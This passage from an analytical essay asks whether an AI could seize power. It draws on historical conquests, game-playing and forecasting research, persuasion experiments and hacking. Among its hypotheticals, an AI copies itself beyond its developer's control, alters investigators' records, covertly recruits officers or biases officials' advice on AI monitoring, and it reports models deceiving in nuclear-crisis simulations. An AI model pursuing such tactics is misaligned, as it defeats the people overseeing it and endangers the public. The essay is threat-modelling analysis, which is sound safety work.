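Historians also object to crediting the conquest to a handful of exceptional men. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall points out that indigenous allies did most of the fighting, for their own reasons. The Tlaxcalans, for instance, were using the Spaniards against an old enemy. Restall adds that capturing rulers and recruiting local allies were standard Spanish methods by 1519, so they are poor evidence that Cortés was a genius. This fits Kokotajlo's emphasis on experience. But the allies' role makes the fall of Tenochtitlan look more like a revolt that foreigners joined and later came to control, and it makes the allies' failure to stop the Spaniards afterwards harder to explain than the city's fall.

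Some expeditions failed, although Kokotajlo says the conquistadors had few failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four of them reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro in Peru, led some 600 men through what is now the southeastern United States from 1539. He died there and conquered nothing. He had the same sort of weapons as Pizarro and had seen Pizarro's methods first-hand, but he never found an emperor whose capture would give him a working administration. Even Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea trade open to his rivals.

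### A seizure of power from inside

The Bolsheviks took over Russia from within, without better weapons than the government. At the start of 1917 they were a party of perhaps 24,000 members in a country of well over 100 million people. After the tsar fell, a Provisional Government shared authority uneasily with the soviets, councils elected by workers and soldiers. The Bolsheviks promised peace and land, and by September they had a majority in the soviet of the capital, Petrograd.

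That majority let them act through the soviet. In October a committee of the soviet told the city's garrison to take orders only from the committee, and most of the soldiers either complied or stayed out of the way. The committee's forces then occupied bridges, stations and the telegraph office, and arrested the ministers in the Winter Palace, with few deaths.

Vladimir Lenin's abilities clearly mattered in October 1917. He judged how weak the government was and talked a hesitant Central Committee into seizing power. But an armed rising in Petrograd had collapsed in July, after the party gave it half-hearted support, and Lenin had gone into hiding. His abilities can hardly have changed much in three months. In that time, General Lavr Kornilov's failed march on the capital had discredited the government and put weapons in the hands of workers who supported the Bolsheviks.

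Taking the capital was also much easier than keeping the country. The Bolsheviks won only about a quarter of the vote in that November's national election, and dissolved the resulting assembly in January. They then had to fight a years-long civil war, relying on tens of thousands of officers from the old tsarist army. The party lacked expertise it needed, so it conscripted and threatened people who had it.

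### Can the human record tell us about AI?

The human studies cover a narrow range of ability. In the leadership study, an IQ of 128 was near the top of the scale. Even if power depends only weakly on intelligence among people of fairly similar ability, it could depend heavily on intelligence when the differences are much larger. But the steep Finnish curve does not show that power keeps rising with intelligence beyond the human range.

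A weak link between ability and political office also partly reflects what able people choose to do. Many of the clever doctors in the Swedish data presumably never wanted to run the country. The link is therefore weaker evidence of what able people could achieve if they all sought power, and an AI that did seek power might do better than studies of people would suggest.

The evidence about conquerors is biased in the opposite direction. People write books about Cortés and Lenin because they won. Adams and colleagues could count the managers who never reached the top, but nobody has counted everyone with Lenin's abilities who tried to seize a state. Without that count, the famous cases show that such a victory is possible, but very little about how likely it is.

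Humans also cannot copy themselves. In 1520 Cortés had to leave Tenochtitlan to fight Narváez on the coast, so he put a deputy, Pedro de Alvarado, in charge of the men guarding the emperor. Alvarado massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and Cortés came back to a city in revolt. An AI in Cortés's position could have left a copy of itself in charge, with the same plan and the same judgement, including any flaws in it.

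Despite these advantages, an AI would start without the authority of an office or institution, which all these people had or could borrow. A Swedish mayor spends public money because a party chose the mayor and the law gives the office that power. Cortés and Pizarro probably got their first audiences partly because they claimed to represent a great king. The Bolsheviks gave orders in the name of a soviet that soldiers had helped to elect. In each case, the ability of the person giving the orders was only part of the reason people obeyed.

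An AI cannot stand for election or hold a military command, so it would need people who can, like the human faction that an AI advises in Kokotajlo's scenario. Its power would then depend largely on whether others kept obeying the person it advised. The people of Tenochtitlan rose against Cortés even though he still held their emperor captive.

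## Can AI out-plan opponents who adapt?

Strategy differs from the other abilities on the lists because an agent needs it to decide how to use them. An AI might be able to break into a bank's computers, but it would still have to judge whether the money was worth the risk of discovery, and what to do if the bank noticed. Alvarado's men in Tenochtitlan came from the same army as Cortés's, but Alvarado turned the city against the Spanish by attacking at the wrong time.

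What Bostrom calls strategising combines at least five skills. A strategist has to forecast events, including what will happen if it does nothing. It has to work out what its opponents know, what they want and how they would respond to each move. It has to divide money, time and computing power among competing projects. It has to conceal its intentions from anyone who could stop it. When something goes wrong, it has to revise the plan while still pursuing the same goal. An AI could be good at some of these skills and bad at others.

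Opponents who adapt make all five harder. A government that discovers part of an AI's plan will respond, perhaps by removing whatever the plan relied on, whereas an engineer calculating the load on a bridge has no opponent trying to make the design fail.

### Games with hidden information

Researchers have tested AI's strategic ability mainly with games, and the most relevant games hide information. In chess, both sides see the whole board, so a move's value depends only on the position it leads to. In poker, the value of a bet also depends on how the player would have acted with other cards. A player who bets heavily only with strong hands reveals when they have one, and a player who bluffs too often gets called.

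In 2017 Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em. In 2019 its successor, Pluribus, beat professionals at six-player tables. That same year, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II, a war game in which players build economies and armies in real time and cannot see most of the map. It placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players.

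In the board game Diplomacy, seven players also negotiate in private before writing secret orders that all take effect at once. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program, played 40 games in an online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

AI took longer to play Stratego well than poker. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10<sup>33</sup> ways, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands for a hold'em player. DeepMind's DeepNash reached third place among the players on Gravon, an online Stratego site, according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), but the best humans were still ahead.

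*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called Ataraxos that learned Stratego entirely by playing itself. One neural network learned to propose moves and predict who would win, and another learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos sampled plausible arrangements of those pieces, played its candidate moves forward against each, and shifted towards the moves that did best.

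Ataraxos, a Stratego program that cost only a few thousand dollars to train, played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. It won 15, drew four and lost one. The researchers had told Niemeijer that the program would not adapt to him, so he could spend the whole series looking for weaknesses. A three-time world champion considered this a large handicap for the program.

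An AI that doesn't adapt can still beat an opponent who does, if its strategy has few weaknesses. But it is hard to know in advance how many weaknesses a strategy has. In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a Go program that was stronger than any human in ordinary play. He used a tactic that other researchers had found by training a second program to search for weaknesses in the first. The Go program had played millions of games against itself in training, but these had not prepared it for an opponent who deliberately played strangely.

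### Why a takeover is a harder game

Self-play training requires an enormous number of games. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a simple online war game in seven days on four graphics processors. The agent then beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. Their simulator could run more than 40 million frames per second on a single processor. Sokota and colleagues expect their own method to be practical for problems "for which fast, accurate simulators can be constructed".

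Nobody has a fast, accurate simulator of world politics. Games have fixed rules, a short list of legal moves, and a result within minutes or hours. An AI attempting a takeover would get one try. Its opponents could make moves that nobody had listed, such as disconnecting a country's networks or reviving an old treaty, and it might not learn for months whether an early step had been a mistake. If it rehearsed in a simulation that modeled people slightly inaccurately, it could become very good at exploiting those inaccuracies.

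An AI could practise some parts of a campaign more easily than others. It could rehearse an intrusion many times on a copy of the target's software, but it could not rehearse how a particular cabinet would react to news that an AI was loose, because that depends on the personalities involved and the politics of that week.

Unlike specialist game programs, language models have learned from a great deal of history, military theory and game commentary, so they can attempt a new contest without millions of practice rounds. Their results in unfamiliar games are therefore better evidence about takeover than the specialist programs' results, though so far much less impressive.

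### Language models as strategists

General-purpose models can play Diplomacy with no special training, but the 2025 results were mediocre. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) had each model play France 20 times against six copies of a small, fixed opponent. Larger models generally scored higher. Between 6 and 14 per cent of orders contained errors. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points more than the Chinese model Kimi-K2 when players could not negotiate. When they could, its lead fell to 0.65 points, which could easily have been chance.

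Known games are also flawed tests because a model may have read about them. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by generating 50 new betting games with hidden information, in which twelve models played more than 40,000 matches. Models tended to win by more when the researchers told them the opponent's strategy, which suggests that the models had not fully worked it out on their own.

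In *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning*, Wu and Hu (2026) found another weakness in long games of StarCraft II. Over thousands of steps, language models make locally sensible decisions that no longer add up to a plan. Giving the agent a store of successful past games helped, but such a store is less useful in a contest that nobody has played before. *TextCraft* (2026), a war game built for language models, uses an opponent that reacts, because a model that only carries out a fixed plan can look competent until someone interferes with it.

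*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the study that most closely resembles a real confrontation between states. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the other's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither side saw the other's choice before making its own. Occasional accidents replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

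The models could deceive. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, which built trust. Once a crisis turned nuclear, most of its actions went further than it had announced. The models also described one another largely accurately. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on a scale that went up to 1,000, and it won all six of its games against the other two models.

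Its record in games with a deadline was two wins and four losses. GPT-5.2 went the other way, from no wins in four open-ended games to six in eight with a deadline:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 had been cautious, and its opponents learned to expect that. In one 12-turn game, Claude had nearly won the disputed territory by turn 11 and took an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won outright. In another game, Gemini forecast a purely conventional attack on the final turn, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it said it would. GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which a simulated accident then escalated into all-out war.

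An AI trying to take over would be especially prone to this mistake. A government that had tolerated small thefts and minor intrusions for years might behave differently once it realised it could lose everything, so its past restraint would be poor evidence of how it would respond to an attempted takeover.

No model in any of the 21 games chose one of the eight options that involved giving something up. The furthest any model backed down was to the starting position. Human strategists do retreat when they have to. In March 1918 Lenin signed away a huge part of the old Russian empire to Germany because he thought the Bolsheviks would otherwise lose power.

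Payne's experiment is limited evidence about deadlines because each deadline came with its own scenario, and he could not fully separate their effects. The samples are small, and the models are no longer among the best. All the opponents were AIs, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether any of these models would have outwitted an experienced human government.

### How real agents compare at engineering and strategy

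For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the evaluation group METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how staff used them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start and sustain a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

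The agents were very good at software engineering. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, when progress was easy to verify. These included rebuilding existing programs, finding vulnerabilities and making code run faster. On one benchmark, agents had to recreate a complex program in a different language without seeing the original source code.

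The AI agents METR assessed did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or modelling an adversary. METR's assessment used six benchmarks, company information, public evidence and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.

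The companies had some influence over what METR published. They could withdraw without public notice and redact private information, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. These arrangements would tend to hide dangerous abilities more than weaknesses, which is a reason for a little caution about the finding of poor strategy.

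A likely explanation for the gap is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that score well. A computer can score a program by running it, but nobody can quickly score a plan for outmanoeuvring a rival company over two years. If so, the weakness could shrink once developers find good substitutes for scoring such plans directly. Simulated conflicts are an obvious candidate, though they have the drawbacks of other simulations.

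*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next large capability study, published on 20 November, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's measurements of time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Newsroom America's summary of the results, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve rapidly on work that computers can check but still lagged on judgment. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

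Models' judgment also improved. Newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But work inside AI companies looks harder than the benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

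This evidence doesn't overturn METR's spring findings, and it concerns only part of them. Designing an evaluation and marking a philosophical argument both take judgment, but neither involves an opponent who is trying to win. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise with the companies in late 2026.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is the part of strategy where AI has come closest to the best humans. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score, the average of

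(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability given to an event and *o* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, July 2025) tested models on 464 questions and found that they appeared to beat the human crowd but clearly trailed superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continuing test called ForecastBench, later put the gap between models and superforecasters at 0.017 Brier points. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that models would catch up in November 2026.

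AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters by July. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines forecasts from several models. The system ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets, which more often require judgment about one-off events.

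Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts were made in 2024 by people working largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams and when they keep updating their forecasts. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions settled so far skew towards the shortest time horizons.

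On the forecasting site Metaculus, people and bots answer the same questions in the same season, so the complaint about old human forecasts does not apply. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported on 1 December that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points. The four best individual forecasters were still human.

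Planning takes more than good forecasting. The questions on these sites are about events that the forecaster doesn't control and that the forecast won't change. The forecaster Robert de Neufville notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that someone making a decision also needs to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it less likely. An AI planning a takeover would have to forecast the results of each move it could make, including how people would react if they realized what it was doing.

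### How much better than humans could a planner be?

If the best human strategists are already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, a superhuman strategist may not be much more dangerous than a human one. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in 2022 that AI would not take over the world through superior long-term planning, because the future is chaotic and the advantage of processing more information shrinks the further ahead one plans. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events.

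Chaos can limit how much extra intelligence helps a planner. Suppose a small error in a planner's picture of the world doubles every month. A planner whose initial error is 1,000 times smaller can predict only about ten months further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Errors in political forecasts don't grow this regularly, but the effects of some assassinations, epidemics and quarrels spread in a similar way.

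ForecastBench offers some support for a ceiling. It gives forecasters the current market price for each of its market questions. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, calculated that 442 of the forecasters with enough settled questions to test had done worse than repeating that price, and that none had beaten it after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. But failing to beat a market on a limited set of questions does not prove that the market is unbeatable. Good Judgment says that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on American interest-rate decisions.

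People who expect more room for improvement reply that an AI does not need to see far ahead if it has a small advantage it can use repeatedly. A bettor with a 55 per cent chance of winning each of a series of equal, independent bets has about an 82 per cent chance of winning most of 100 bets, and a better than 99.9 per cent chance of winning most of 1,000. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) reports meeting a founder whose forecasting AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, which is nearly 16 doublings. Founders whose systems lost everything are less likely to talk about it, so one such success is weak evidence of how large the edge typically is.

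There is also evidence that skill matters more, rather than less, as contests become more complicated. In the tournament run by Shadarevian and colleagues, the gap between the best and worst models was 1.7 times as wide on the eight hardest games as across all 50, or 1.35 times under another way of scaling the payoffs. However, even the hardest games had known rules.

Speed may matter as much as depth. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, used to think models lacked the judgment to compete with top forecasters. He now thinks humans often rely on judgment because proper analysis would take too long, and that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. An AI with merely good judgment could examine hundreds of possible responses to a move before a committee of ministers could meet. It would lose much of this advantage if the ministers' own AIs were equally fast.

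The argument that small advantages add up fits some parts of a takeover better than others. Gaining resources can involve thousands of separate trades and contracts, and one bad trade need not ruin the rest. Overcoming organised opposition might depend on a few decisions that the AI cannot repeat, made while its opponents are watching for its next move. A modest advantage in planning could therefore make an AI rich without giving it good odds in a confrontation. Unpredictability would hurt the defenders too, but they need less foresight. A government that can't predict an AI's next move can still cut the power to its data centres if it knows where they are.

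## How much power could persuasion give an AI?

A government that wants to cut the power to an AI's data centres needs officials to recommend it and workers to carry it out. An AI that could influence those people might not have to plan better than they do. Bostrom, Carlsmith, Shevlane and colleagues, and the RAND team all include some form of persuasion in their lists of abilities.

Persuasion covers at least three abilities: changing someone's opinion in a conversation, building trust and dependence over months, and leading an organisation or coalition. Researchers have run very large experiments on opinion change, but fewer experiments on trust and hardly any on leadership. Success at one is weak evidence about the others, since a good salesman may be hopeless at holding an alliance together.

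### Changing opinions in a conversation

In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. After three rounds, their belief in it had fallen by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes political conversations with AI persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a control group, the average version of the AI moved opinion by 9.4 points.

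The model was most persuasive when told to give people facts and evidence. This instruction was 27 per cent more effective than telling it to be as persuasive as it could, and it also beat instructions to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51 per cent. In the most successful method, a second model predicted which of a dozen or more possible replies would change the person's mind most, and the AI sent that one. Giving the AI information about the person added less than one point.

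Methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 15.9 points, with nearly 30 per cent of claims inaccurate. The falsehoods were probably a by-product, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive. Rand, who worked on the study, says in the Science News article *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than truth. The models may have made more false claims because they had to keep producing facts and ran out of good ones.

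Voters in the US presidential race were harder to move. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested conversations in which a model argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. About 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles took part. In the United States, a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and a pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Donald Trump. The shifts in Canada and Poland were around 10 points. Roughly a third of the effect remained after a month.

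AI can also persuade people better than skilled humans can, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with several groups of people, who competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters among them, including four world champions, helped choose the issues and had three weeks' notice.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
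|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it wrote and how quickly. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. So these models had no special understanding of people that made each sentence more persuasive. An AI would lose much of its lead over a human rival if the person it wanted to persuade had time for only a few short messages.

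Most of the effect also wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

### Getting people to act

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can change what people do as well as what they think. They asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. This suggests that it would be easier for an AI to mobilise sympathisers than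 to make opponents act against their convictions.

In the contest with human experts, people could give away part of a £1 bonus, and the AI raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity, and discussing the decision with an AI or another person did not change their choices. With only about 150 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

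All these researchers paid people to have the conversation. In ordinary life, an AI first has to get someone's attention. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much difference that makes in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot that 3,160 Americans used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

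The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single conversation shifted them by 0.36. The covert chatbot found a chance to make its argument in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was meant to persuade never heard the argument. The effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations after adjusting for this, probably because a passing remark is weaker than a sustained discussion. People also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

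A determined AI might do better, since Velez and colleagues deliberately restrained theirs and changed only its instructions, not its training. But arguing more forcefully would make the AI easier to catch.

### From opinions to power

A small effect can decide a close election. Suppose 5 per cent of voters talk with a persuasive AI, and a net 3 per cent of those voters switch from one candidate to the other. Each switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, so the margin changes by

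0.05 × 0.03 × 2 = 0.003,

or 0.3 percentage points. Trump won Michigan in 2016 by 0.23 points.

But the other campaign can use AI too, and voters also hear from friends, newspapers and advertisers. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon writes that AI is unlikely to shape election results significantly in the near future. Even if an AI did swing an election, the winner would be a human politician with no obligation to it, and the AI would still have to influence that politician in office.

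A coup requires much more from each recruit than a change of opinion. A general who betrays the state risks prison or death, and has to believe that other officers will join in. An average ten-point shift in people's views on public policy is almost no guide to how many generals would join one.

An AI could instead approach many officers and hope that a few were willing. If one in 1,000 would agree, it could expect to recruit five by approaching 5,000. But if each of the others had even a 1 per cent chance of reporting the approach, somebody almost certainly would. If the AI approached 100 officers, there would be only a 37 per cent chance that nobody reported it, and it would probably find no recruits.

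An AI trying to lead a coalition would be at a disadvantage if it had nothing to offer, however well it argued. The blog post *levels of superpersuasion* points out that people often persuade others by giving them something they want, such as money, status or company. Cortés, for example, could offer the Tlaxcalans help against an old enemy. The post also suggests that famously charismatic leaders owed much to their circumstances. Grigori Rasputin gained influence over the Russian royal family partly because they believed he could heal their sick son, and other members of the elite responded by murdering him.

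### Trust and dependence

An AI that people already trust doesn't have to compete for their attention in the same way. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to vary how strongly it encouraged users to form a relationship with it.

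Models that sought a relationship increased people's sadness at the end of conversations by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and their reliance on the AI by nearly 3 points. People at first rated these models 11 points more engaging than other models, but the gap shrank to 4. Among participants, 23 per cent came to want the AI more while liking it less. Moderate warmth worked best because the most intense version put people off.

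*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes a study in which people discussed personal issues with an AI for five minutes a day. After 28 days, their preference for seeking support from humans had fallen by 10.3 per cent, and their preference for AI had risen by 11.6 per cent.

This kind of attachment can make an AI harder to remove. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI still retired it from ChatGPT the following February. Defending a product they liked demanded little of the protesters, far less than obeying an AI against their government would.

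### Could persuasion become far stronger?

People who expect AI to become much more persuasive often compare humans to children. AI Impacts, in *argument for ai x risk from loss of control through inferiority*, quotes Ajeya Cotra's example of an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has no real adult allies. The child would have to rely on adults without being able to judge their work properly. Humans might be in a similar position when they train systems much smarter than themselves.

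The comparison helps explain why the child might accept bad advice, but it is weaker evidence that an adult can talk a child into anything. Parents often fail to persuade eight-year-olds by argument. They also have physical strength and control of the household, which an AI might lack.

Another argument is that an AI could use intimate knowledge of each person to persuade them. Someone's messages might reveal their debts, their resentments and the friends whose opinions they respect. So far, personalisation has added little. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But such experiments use far less information than years of private correspondence would contain, so they can't rule out a larger effect if an AI had access to that correspondence.

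A modest advantage in persuasion might also be enough if an AI could influence a few powerful people or attract devoted followers. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* compares such an AI to a god that answers prayers, and suggests it would have an easier time than human cult leaders. The post concedes that adults are hard to convert, and that religions tend to grow mostly in other ways, such as high birth rates or military conquest.

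No human or AI has shown anything close to certain success at persuading an unwilling person to do something drastic. Real prisoners, for example, rarely talk their way out of prison. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in *levels of superpersuasion*, is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. The best-known evidence on the other side is a set of role-playing games in which Yudkowsky played an AI asking a human to release it. He reported winning three of five, but never published the conversations, and the other players knew they were talking to Yudkowsky and that no real AI would escape.

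The human experts matched an AI that wrote at their speed, so current models provide little evidence of a new kind of persuasive power. But these results don't establish an upper limit on AI persuasion either. Training models for persuasion made them more persuasive in 2025, and nobody has published an experiment in which a much more capable AI spent months trying to persuade one person.

### Influence through advice

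People come to an AI adviser wanting an answer, so it doesn't have to overcome resistance. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45 per cent of 121 participants said they asked chatbots about personal decisions at least a few times a week. Officials also consult AI, and Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often used it for a second opinion. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* cites the American defence secretary's announcement in January 2026 that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network.

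People act on AI advice, though not blindly. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) gave 400 South Korean pension savers either an aggressive or a conservative recommendation from an AI. The typical person who changed their portfolio made about half the recommended adjustment. Two frontier models had produced substantially different recommendations from the same information, so a saver's risk depended partly on which model they consulted.

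Some users let an AI make most of a decision for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found cases in which Claude wrote entire personal messages that users apparently sent unchanged. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations had a severe potential to disempower the user, but users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with greater potential for disempowerment. A company that trains its models to please users could therefore encourage dependence without meaning to.

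*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical politician whose AI claims that a longtime human adviser is disloyal. The AI has been right about many surprising things before. Staff who use the same AI agree with it, and when the politician asks for evidence that the adviser is loyal, it offers only weak arguments. The AI may not have to lie, since it can choose which facts to mention. An official who insists on checking everything may lose out to colleagues who trust their AIs and work faster.

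The covert chatbot failed because it had too few chances to influence the relevant decisions, but this would matter much less for an AI that advises officials. A minister choosing a new head of cybersecurity would ask the AI about exactly that. Suppose the AI advised on 100 close appointments and raised its preferred candidate's chance from 50 to 60 per cent each time. It would get about ten more of its candidates appointed than an unbiased adviser would. Even an investigator who knew which candidates it preferred would find the pattern suspicious but not conclusive, because chance alone would produce 60 or more successes in about one of every 35 such series.

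An AI's advice would have to remain plausible, however. On its recommendation, a minister might appoint an unexpected candidate to a job but would be very unlikely to hand over command of the army. Bad results could also ruin the AI's reputation, and people harmed by its advice would have a reason to investigate. Its best opportunities would probably be decisions that seem routine, such as how closely to monitor AI systems or which company should run a government network.

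Asking a rival company's AI for a second opinion would help if the two systems had different biases. But a rival AI without access to the same files might not detect what the first had left out. If both were aiming for the same outcome, their agreement would only make the minister more confident in bad advice.

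## How much power could hacking give an AI?

An AI that was good at hacking could read a ministry's files, empty a bank account or shut down a machine without anyone's agreement, whereas an AI adviser can influence only the people who consult it.

### What a hacker can and cannot gain

Hacking would probably help an AI most by letting it gain resources. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, the largest theft of its kind. But Christiano thought it unlikely that a team with a budget about that size could outcompete the rest of the world. Stolen money is also harder to spend than earned money, because investigators try to trace and freeze it. Stolen computing power might be more useful to an AI, which could use it to run extra copies of itself.

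Hacking could also help an AI avoid shutdown. It might copy itself to computers that its developer doesn't control, read investigators' messages, or alter the records they rely on. It would still need good strategy to use what it learned.

Hackers facing organised opposition have mostly caused disruption, and it has usually been brief. In December 2015 an attack on Ukraine's electricity companies cut off power to about 225,000 customers, but engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. About an hour before invading in February 2022, Russia disabled a satellite network that the Ukrainian army used, but the Russian army still failed to take Kyiv.

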